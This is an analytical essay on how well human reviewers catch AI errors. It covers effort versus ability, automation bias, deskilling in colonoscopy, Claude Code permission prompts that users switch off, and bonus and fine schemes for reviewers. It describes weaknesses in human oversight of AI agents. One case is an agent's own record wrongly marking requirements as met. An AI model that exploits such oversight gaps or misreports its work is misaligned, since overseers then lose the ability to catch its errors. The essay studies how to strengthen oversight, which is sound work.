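A machine can lower people's effort without being better than they are. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019), people worked in lines of three, each copying one colour of a pattern before passing it on. In 12 of the 20 sessions, a program that performed about as well as the average person took one of the three places.

People in the groups with a program each produced about 8 cents' worth less per five-minute period, a drop of 2% to 3%. They did not report feeling worse about the work. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that this is because people work partly for one another. They may want to help a colleague, keep up with one or avoid being seen to let one down, and none of these reasons applies when the colleague is a program.

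Several details fit this explanation. When the group shared its earnings equally, the program mainly reduced the output of people who had been generous to others in a separate test. When each person earned only what they produced, it mainly reduced the output of people who disliked earning less than others. These envious people apparently competed with other people but not with the program.

The published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), concludes that the loss is greatest when people share the team's earnings. The figures in the working paper support that only weakly. Output fell by 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under individual pay, and both estimates have standard errors of more than 5 cents.

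The finding most relevant to reviewers is that, under team pay, people in the middle of the line produced about 35 cents more when the next worker was a person than when it was the program. Each group had one program, so anyone in the middle with a person after them had the program before them. Many reviewers likewise receive work from a machine and pass it on to people who depend on it. If the finding holds for them, they may work harder than someone who checks a person's work and then hands it to a machine. But the estimate comes from only 68 observations and is about four times the overall effect of having a program in the group, so it is probably too high.

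People also seem to work differently for an AI evaluator. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people produced more when they knew that an AI, rather than a person, would assess their work, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. This looks more like people working towards what they think the evaluator will reward than a general loss of effort. Reviewers whose decisions are assessed by an AI might similarly get through more cases and examine each one less carefully.

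### When a stronger partner raises effort

Weaker team members sometimes work harder because their partner is better, which psychologists call the Köhler effect. According to *Effects of the Interactive Features of Virtual Partner on Individual Exercise Level*, software-generated exercise partners can also produce this effect, and it is strongest when partners do a task jointly. One cause is that the weaker partners see their contribution as essential to the team's success.

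*Silence is Golden* (Irwin, Feltz and Kerr, 2013) describes the effect as occurring in conjunctive tasks, where a group can do no better than its weakest member. Suppose two partners hold a plank and the team's time ends when either of them drops. The stronger partner can't add to the team's time once the weaker one drops, so the weaker one has a good reason to hold on.

Requiring a person's approval before anything goes ahead, as an employer can, makes review resemble a conjunctive task, but a reviewer can give that approval without reading anything. Their attention is essential only when the AI has made an error that nobody else will catch, and they do not know in advance when that will be. The exercise experiments do not show that compulsory approval would keep reviewers attentive, because a person cannot pretend to hold a plank.

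Losing to a machine can also improve people's performance on mental tasks. In two experiments, people who believed that an AI had outperformed them on a test of mental control or intelligence later did better, if they did not feel threatened or uncomfortable. Many people who work beside an AI that could take their job may not meet that condition.

*Social comparison threat and coping* summarises research showing that comparison with someone better can motivate people if that person's success seems attainable and demotivate them if it does not. Few reviewers can hope to beat a superior AI at the whole task, but they may be able to catch one kind of error that the AI often makes, which would be a more realistic goal.

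A competent AI may discourage people less if it leaves them something to decide. In *The New Social Image* (2026), people rated jobs done with AI systems that differed in competence and in how much they did without being asked. The average rating of how motivating the job was came to about 22 when the AI was both highly competent and highly proactive, and between 44 and 50 for the other three combinations. Ratings of autonomy followed the same pattern. These ratings measure opinions about jobs rather than effort, but they suggest that a reviewer who only sees finished work may find the job much less motivating than one who decides what an equally good AI should do.

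### Which review jobs resemble subtractive pay

A review job resembles subtractive pay when a better AI worsens the reviewer's prospects. This is clearest when an employer ranks reviewers against the AI and bases bonuses or promotions on the ranking. A reviewer could then do the same work as last year and earn less because the AI had improved.

Rankings can also discourage people when no machine is involved. Asri and Asri (2026) report in *Rethinking worker motivation* that bonuses for top performers lowered productivity in a large online experiment, and that discouraged workers were more likely to quit early. In research described by the Rotman School of Management, people who imagined getting lower performance ratings than robots reported less job security, commitment and satisfaction. People in that research felt threatened by robots even when nobody directly compared the two, so abolishing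 rankings might not remove the threat. But people who imagine a bad rating may not accurately predict how hard they would work after getting one.

Fear of replacement is subtractive in that a better AI makes the reviewer more likely to lose their job. But in the robot-arm experiments every extra point was guaranteed to help, and a worried reviewer has no such guarantee. If the employer will decide purely on the AI's accuracy and cost, the reviewer's effort cannot save the job, so they have a reason to stop trying whether or not they are loss averse. If the employer will keep reviewers who catch important errors, the same fear could make them work harder. None of these experiments tested people who thought their job depended on the result.

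The robot-arm experiments are a poor guide to what happens when reviewers are paid for each error they catch. This payment can look subtractive too, because reviewers earn less as the AI makes fewer mistakes. But a more accurate AI also makes each check less likely to pay, whereas the experiments deliberately kept the value of extra effort constant.

Many other arrangements are not subtractive. A reviewer with a secure job and a fixed salary loses nothing when the AI does well. A reviewer who shares a bonus for the joint result gains from a better AI, as the students did under additive pay. The mathematicians who simplified Claude's algorithm and signed the paper were in a similar position, since a better algorithm improved their paper. People in these jobs may still feel less capable beside the AI, but the robot-arm results give no reason to expect them to work less because of it.

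Even in a subtractive job, the effect measured so far is small. If the whole 8.4% fall in the robot-arm experiment carried over to error detection, a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would catch about 73%. Experiments lasting less than an hour cannot show whether the fall would grow over months of working beside a superior AI or fade as people got used to it. But discouragement of this size is far too weak to explain why testers answering Claude Code's permission prompts, who had not been asked to compete with the AI, were less than a third as likely to stop a dangerous command late in a long session as early on.

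## When AI errors get through, was the reviewer inattentive or unable to see them?

An employer whose reviewers keep missing errors has to decide whether to get them to try harder or help them recognise more errors. Discouragement and skimped checking both reduce effort, but neither matters much if reviewers could not have recognised most of the errors they missed.

### How to tell effort from ability

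The natural test is to give a random half of the reviewers a reason or a chance to try harder, such as extra time, pay for each error they catch or a warning that some outputs are wrong. If they catch more errors than the other half, reviewers had been missing errors for lack of effort. If they try harder but catch no more, they lacked the ability.

Suppose reviewers normally catch 40 of 100 errors, and a large bonus raises this to 70. Lack of effort then explains at least 30 of the 60 errors they originally missed. They may be unable to see the other 30, or the bonus may not have been enough to get their full attention.

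A rise in detection after a warning can also be misleading. The warning may just make people more suspicious, so that they reject more outputs, whether right or wrong. If they go from rejecting 40% of wrong outputs to 60%, but also from 10% of correct outputs to 30%, they have not become much better at telling the two apart. A warning may also reveal where the error is. Telling a programmer that the code contains a mistake only gives them a reason to look, but telling them that it mishandles refunds also shows them where to look.

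None of the main 2026 studies of people overseeing AI ran this test in full, but several recorded what people were doing when they missed an error. Those records give a rough idea of the answer.

### Checks that could not find the defect

In their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. The defect survived in 43 of them.

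| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem that wasn't the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, an agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this error, and neither might asking the agent to check its own work. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

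The six participants who stopped at the mandatory check are the clearest cases of too little effort. The last 14 tasks in the table look more like failures of ability, since the participants made a real attempt but chose the wrong test, misread the result or could not repair the code. The 23 generic checks could reflect either problem. Someone may rerun the supplied example because it is quick or because they can't think of a better test. One participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes".

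Skill mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and skilled people may also check more because checking is easier for them. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The closest thing to a warning came halfway through, when participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They went beyond the mandatory check about 92% of the time in both halves, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Many participants, then, could probably have done better from the start. One said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". But everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the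 improvement. Learning what kind of trap to expect also makes people better able to find it, as well as giving them a reason to try.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found tentative signs that an obvious failure briefly makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had openly failed the checks in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that drop is real, it must come from attention, because people don't lose an ability in the course of one task.

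Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when these came before the obvious failure. If the extra care had simply worn off, participants who had a correct task between the obvious failure and the silent defect should have gone back to about 39%, but they fixed only 9%. That group had only six people, so chance may explain much of the result.

### What people missed in agents' records

A programmer can at least run the code, but people who oversee other kinds of agent often have to rely on a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who reviewed a web-browsing agent.

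In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 attempts at it, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

Other mistakes in the study had different causes. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

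The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text citing its evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right about wrong results | Right about correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

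People who approved wrong results often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. The specification may have helped because it showed people what to check. People using it also took a third longer, partly because they went back to the full record more often, so it may have helped by making them put in more effort. Each summary was also tested on a different set of tasks, and the tasks used with the specification may have been easier.

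In the third study, participants used the new display described earlier, which built this specification into the agent's full record. They judged 48 results with it and 48 with the ordinary record, and half of each set was wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, and that accuracy differed only because they rejected two correct results when using the ordinary record.

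People who caught an error took 3.8 minutes with the new display instead of 4.5, but the display didn't help them catch more errors. It should have if the main obstacle had been the effort of searching the record. This is some evidence that the problem was ability, though with 24 wrong results per display, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The display was also partly to blame. The researchers based its contents on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. When people approved a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

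These participants could also redo the task in a browser, and many did. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life. Ordinary reviewers may therefore catch fewer than half of such errors, partly because they make less effort.

### Two answers instead of one

Reviewers who can't judge an answer unaided might do better if the AI also shows them its second choice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered general and specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and deception. To test the assistance, Xu and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was least confident, since human help should be most useful there.

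On 122 of these questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people working alone 28.4%. People who saw the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted the AI's correct answers and did not learn to overrule its wrong ones. This is probably right, but the study does not show that the second answer was useless. The gain was smaller on the questions the AI got wrong, but those were more than 60% of the total, so they account for about a third of the overall improvement. A larger study might find that this smaller gain is real.

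Xu and colleagues attribute the weak result on questions the AI got wrong to overreliance, which implies that people could have done better if they had trusted the AI less. Some of their observations support this. On tedious questions, participants used the suggested answer as a shortcut instead of checking it. They also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. But people got only 28% of these questions right without an AI answer, so many of the questions were too hard for them to answer correctly just by trusting the AI less.

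The results of a second kind of help better indicate which questions needed effort and which needed ability. The AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, where much of the difficulty is the reading, but lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, where people without the training will struggle however much time they have. These figures are rough because the eight sets averaged only about 15 questions each.

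Splitting the questions into smaller ones did not help people detect deception. The AI's smaller questions were about the apparent subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the other speaker was behaving suspiciously. Trying harder to answer them would therefore not have revealed the deception.

All of these participants were laypeople, and experts might have overruled the AI more successfully, especially on the science questions. Across the larger set of questions, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%, so even a reviewer who always knew when to overrule the AI could have raised its accuracy from about 69% to 78% at most.

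### Chosen lapses and unnoticed ones

When reviewers make too little effort, it also matters whether they know it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users and found that some had deliberately checked less, while others noticed only afterwards that they had. One interviewee scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

The programming experiment suggests that many people are partly aware of their lapses. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked indicated whether they had found the defect better than their confidence did. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they fixed the defect, and one said the opposite. However, they gave these ratings after each task, and finding a defect may make people feel thorough.

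Usage records show that many Claude Code users deliberately reduce their checking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. If a dangerous command gets through in one of those sessions, the user had no prompt to review, so neither inattention to a prompt nor inability to understand it explains the failure.

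In Anthropic's figures from early 2026, as reported by Blockchain News, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who have used it about 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

The extra interruptions do not necessarily mean that experienced users are better at spotting trouble. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if people objected to the agent's actions as often as before. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of mind.

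Growing trust does not fully explain the rise in automatic approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that some users may just be configuring Claude Code to suit preferences they already had, since it asks for manual approval by default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that the product itself kept improving. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other new users from the start.

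Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence about errors, but it doesn't establish why testers approved the commands. Fading attention may explain why they caught fewer late in a session, but about 83% of those shown the command early also approved it. They may not have been reading the prompts from the start, or they may have read the command and not understood the danger. Telling a random half of the testers that one prompt would be dangerous would have done much to show which explanation was right.

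### Errors that people cannot see, and errors that AI cannot

Some top experts make mistakes in their own field that an AI doesn't. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading specialist up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

The graders had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each case. A reviewer who trusted the original solutions would have overruled the AI each time and made the results worse.

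Lack of effort probably does not explain most of these mistakes, although some physicists may have taken less care over an unpublished exercise than over a paper. The errors were found because two solutions disagreed and someone could ask the right specialist. Most reviewers do not have a second solution, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

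Faulty answer keys seem to be common in the field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts re-examined AI answers marked wrong on six sets of physics problems. Errors in the problem sets accounted for 63% of the cases. In many of these, the AI had found the correct solution and the official one was wrong.

Better models also seem to leave errors that are harder to find. In *TheoPhysEval*, two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions on a problem with four, which an expert would probably notice. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer, subtler mistakes. In one, it used starting values from a closely related paper instead of those in the question. Someone checking its mathematics line by line could find nothing wrong. This matters for the view that reviewers stop checking because errors become rare, since each remaining error may also take more skill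 to recognise.

But a superior AI can also fail at things that almost anyone can do. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they were right every time across a group of four related questions for only about 86% of the groups. Problems with reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

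Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a model's failure on them would be surprising, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary work. But the failures show that a reviewer may sometimes need only to look carefully at the picture to catch a very good AI's mistake. A reviewer with normal eyesight who approves a wrong count of mugs probably didn't count them.

*HumanVQA* (2026) tested people and models on the same image questions and found that each group did better on some of them. At least 85% of people correctly answered each of 518 questions, but only 261 of these were answered correctly by all 11 of the strongest models of one type. All 11 models also correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the people got right.

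The models had few errors in common on the easy questions. Only two of the 518 were answered wrongly by nine or more of the 11 models. A reviewer can't simply memorise a list of things that AI gets wrong, because the list would differ for each model.

In *HumanVQA*, some people also had something like a warning because they knew the question when they looked at the picture, while others learned it only afterwards. Knowing the question generally helped, as it should if people need to know where to look. It did not help on the questions that people missed and a model got right. This suggests that people lacked the ability to answer them, but the study selected these questions because people got them wrong when they did know the question. That selection would make knowing the question look unhelpful even if it made some difference.

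### When skipped checks become lost skill

Lack of effort is easier to distinguish from lack of ability on a single day than over several years, because people keep many skills only by using them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described as one of the "ironies of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on their users, and that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop the skills to oversee the agent.

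The reviewer in the earlier example who recognised 80% of errors but looked properly at only half the items was catching 40%. Suppose that after a few years of this they recognise only 60%, and so catch 30% at their usual level of effort. A bonus that got them to look properly at everything would now raise their detection rate to only 60%, instead of the original 80%. An employer who first ran the test at this point would blame ability for errors that began with a lack of effort.

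The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had begun using an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors were using it for only some patients.

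Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

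The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. Nobody examined the same patients twice, so we can't know how many growths the doctors missed.

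Examinations with the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If lost skill caused the fall, the centres did no better with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier. But a busier schedule or healthier patients would produce the same pattern, with the AI offsetting part of the fall.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People who had done thousands of colonoscopies probably would not forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and looked less actively when it was off. That would be a lapse of attention, which a reminder or a few weeks without the AI might reverse. The study did not retest the doctors after such a break, which would have helped to distinguish a habit from a lost skill.

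There is less evidence from programming. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The programming experiment gives some reason to worry, since participants with more general programming skill found more defects, but those with more experience with AI agents did not. If people spend time directing agents instead of programming, they may become worse at reviewing code even as they grow more comfortable with the tools that write it.

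Beginners may have more to lose than experienced doctors or programmers, because they have not yet learned the skill. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* would until recently have made good first projects for young physicists. They now think it appropriate to assign such problems to new researchers only if everyone understands that the aim is practice rather than the result. A student who takes the AI's answer saves up to several days of work, but may not be able to recognise the same kind of error later, however hard they try.

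## Can pay, responsibility and a clearer role keep reviewers engaged?

Reviewers miss some errors they could have caught. The obvious remedy is to reward them more for each error they catch, though pay can't help them see errors beyond their ability. How much larger the reward needs to be depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong.

### What a catch has to be worth

Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer c in time and effort, the AI is wrong with probability q, and a careful check finds an error that is there with probability d. A reviewer who checks finds an error with probability qd, so a bonus of B per error found makes checking worthwhile only if qdB is at least c. The smallest bonus that works is

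B = c/(qd)

The table assumes that a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per error found | Checks per error found | Chance of finding nothing in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 | 12.5 | under 0.1% |
| 1% | $625 | 125 | 45% |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | 1,250 | 92% |

The bonus has to grow tenfold each time the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level. An employer who switches to a better AI without raising the bonus therefore weakens reviewers' incentive to check.

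The employer pays an average of $5 per check at every error rate, so a better AI does not raise the cost of checking, but it does make the reviewer's income less predictable. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who puts $500 worth of effort into 100 checks will probably earn nothing and occasionally earn $6,250. Most people would want extra money for taking that risk. A flat $5 per check would remove the risk, but reviewers would earn just as much for pretending to check.

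By the same figures, an employer spends $6,250 to catch one error when the error rate is 0.1%. That makes sense only if the error would have cost more than $6,250. Otherwise, the employer should pay for less checking.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who makes no effort catches nothing. If an effortless glance catches 30% of errors, careful checking adds only 50 percentage points, and the bonus at a 1% error rate must rise from $625 to $1,000. The employer then pays an average of $8 per check, including $3 for errors a glance would have caught.

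### How such bonuses go wrong

A reviewer can collect this bonus without reading anything. At a 1% error rate and $625 per error, someone who rejects every output earns an average of $6.25 per output for no effort, while an honest reviewer earns $5 for $5 worth of effort.

A fine for each wrong rejection would help. A fine of about $6.31 would make blanket rejection unprofitable, but it is too small to make reviewers selective, because they would still gain by rejecting anything with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. In general, with a bonus B and a fine F, reviewers gain by rejecting when the chance of an error is above F/(B + F). This has the same form as the earlier rule for when an override is worthwhile. To get reviewers to follow that rule, the employer should make the ratio of bonus to fine equal the ratio of harm from a missed error to harm from a needless rejection.

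If missing an error does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, a $625 bonus for catching an error should come with a fine of about $69 for each wrong rejection. A careful reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs would then lose an average of about 69 cents per check in fines, so the bonus and the fine must both be slightly higher to keep checking worthwhile.

Paying reviewers a bonus for each error they find also gives them a reason not to report recurring faults. A reviewer who notices that the AI mishandles every refund can earn the bonus each time until the developer hears about it. An employer could pay separately for reports of recurring faults. Every version of the scheme also needs someone to decide whether a rejected output was wrong, which in difficult work may take a second expert.

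### Does money make people catch more AI errors?

Experiments have tested much smaller payments than these, with mixed results. The most encouraging results come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people a set of reasoning problems and a chatbot they could consult on all but one. They had secretly set the chatbot to give wrong answers to some of the problems. About half the participants got 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each answer whether it was correct.

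Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, those with pay and feedback rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Those with pay and feedback also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

But Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately. People learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, which reviewers of real work seldom learn so quickly. Pay and feedback also helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. On the one problem that everyone solved alone, 64.2% of people with pay and feedback were right, against 42.4% of the others. When the chatbot was available and wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. So even with pay and feedback, people did about 19 percentage points worse with a faulty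 chatbot available than they did alone.

Another set of experiments varied pay without adding feedback on each answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost.

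In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, pay reduced the number of questions on which they asked the AI from 5.3 out of six to 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% or 28% right with or without money at stake. Pay also raised the share of questions that people with the AI declined from 2% to 8%, while people without it declined 41% at the same stakes.

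With these payments, it makes sense to answer only when more than 50% sure. On average, people with the AI would have earned more by declining every question. They may not have realised this. In a related experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when nothing was at stake, and pay made no clear difference to the confidence of people with the AI. A bonus can't do much for people who are already sure they are right. But the AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong, so they show how people respond to bad advice, not how well they would review the good work of a superior AI.

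Bonuses had very little effect in two other studies that resemble review more closely. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, people working without its help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

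The bonus may have helped unaided people on the harder sentences, which the AI had judged wrongly. Their accuracy on these rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant increase. People who could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people, with or without the bonus. But the 80% target may have been a poor incentive, since it was well above what most people achieved.

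In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half could win an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve accuracy. The prize was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, on top of £1.95 for taking part, and most people were bound to miss out on it.

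Beck and colleagues think participants were already trying hard, in which case a larger prize would not have helped much either. Participants caught 82% of errors in which a number had been garbled, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

### Paying people to work it out themselves

Another approach is to reward people for reaching the right answer independently, whether or not the AI was wrong. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person would be right with probability P_H, the person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

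P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort of working out an answer feels like losing 1 penny, people should follow the AI unless they are at least 17 percentage points more likely than it to be right. A bonus for each right answer they reach independently cancels this bias towards the AI if it equals the value of that effort (here, 1 penny) divided by their chance of being right.

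If a reviewer values the effort at $5 and has an 80% chance of success, that bonus is $6.25, however good the AI becomes. This avoids the lottery-like income that comes from paying a bonus for each error found. But even when the bonus makes up for the effort, reviewers should still follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right, as a superior AI usually is. The bonus also rewards anyone who copies the AI's answer and claims it as their own.

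Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving images for which the AI had low confidence.

| Bonus for solving it oneself | Images where people accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images finished |
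|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| On every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed people's behavior but barely changed their accuracy. Some people gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to solve and gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Many of those matches must have been honest, since two correct answers are always the same, but one participant admitted that when the AI agreed, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment".

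Holstein and colleagues recommend the targeted bonus because it raised accuracy, but the gain was one percentage point, or about 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be far from statistically significant, so the reported p-value below 0.001 is hard to believe. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image. An employer who cares about output might prefer to pay no bonus or a bonus on every image.

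### Feeling accountable

Reviewers may also check because they expect to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation.

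*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is weak evidence that an employer can improve checking by making people accountable, because conscientious people probably both feel accountable and check more, and the experimenters' attempt to make pilots feel accountable did not work. But pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter could hardly have added much to their sense of responsibility. There is more room to increase that feeling in someone who clicks through permission prompts.

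The students and pilots who checked more felt accountable for how they worked with the automation. Reviewers can control how they check a case, but not whether an error is visible to them. An employer who asks them to explain how they checked is therefore holding them accountable for their effort, while punishing every missed error also penalizes them for bad luck and limited ability.

### Letting reviewers gain from a better AI

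The robot-arm experiments suggest that people slow down beside a better machine when its success lowers their pay, but not when its success raises their pay. This is a reason to avoid ranking reviewers against the AI and to give them a share of the reward for good joint results.

Employers can make pay subtractive without intending to. Dreyfuss and colleagues give the example of a car worker who assembles parts for a welding robot. A faster robot helps the worker if the bonus depends on the factory's total output, but it can make the worker look slow if the bonus depends on a personal evaluation. Similarly, reviewers with a target for errors found appear to get worse as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

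Shared gains have a different weakness. They give reviewers no reason to resent the AI, but little reason to check its work either. Suppose each error would cost a company $10,000, and ten reviewers split 10% of whatever they save. Catching an error adds $1,000 to the pool and $100 to each person's pay. At a 1% error rate, a careful check is worth an average of 80 cents to the reviewer who makes it, far less than the $5 of effort it takes. The reviewer also gets $100 whenever a colleague catches an error, so the scheme creates the usual conditions for social loafing.

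The company would have to pay out $6,250 per catch, or 62.5% of what it saves, to make checking worthwhile through the shared pool alone. It could instead limit loafing by combining a smaller shared bonus with something that makes each person's work visible, such as seeded errors.

Neither kind of bonus is likely to change effort greatly, since the size of the prize barely affected people's scores in the robot-arm experiments. Avoiding subtractive pay is still sensible because it costs little.

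### What the job is

Some reviewers work hard at the wrong task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had marked 82 test answers correctly. Most began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's.

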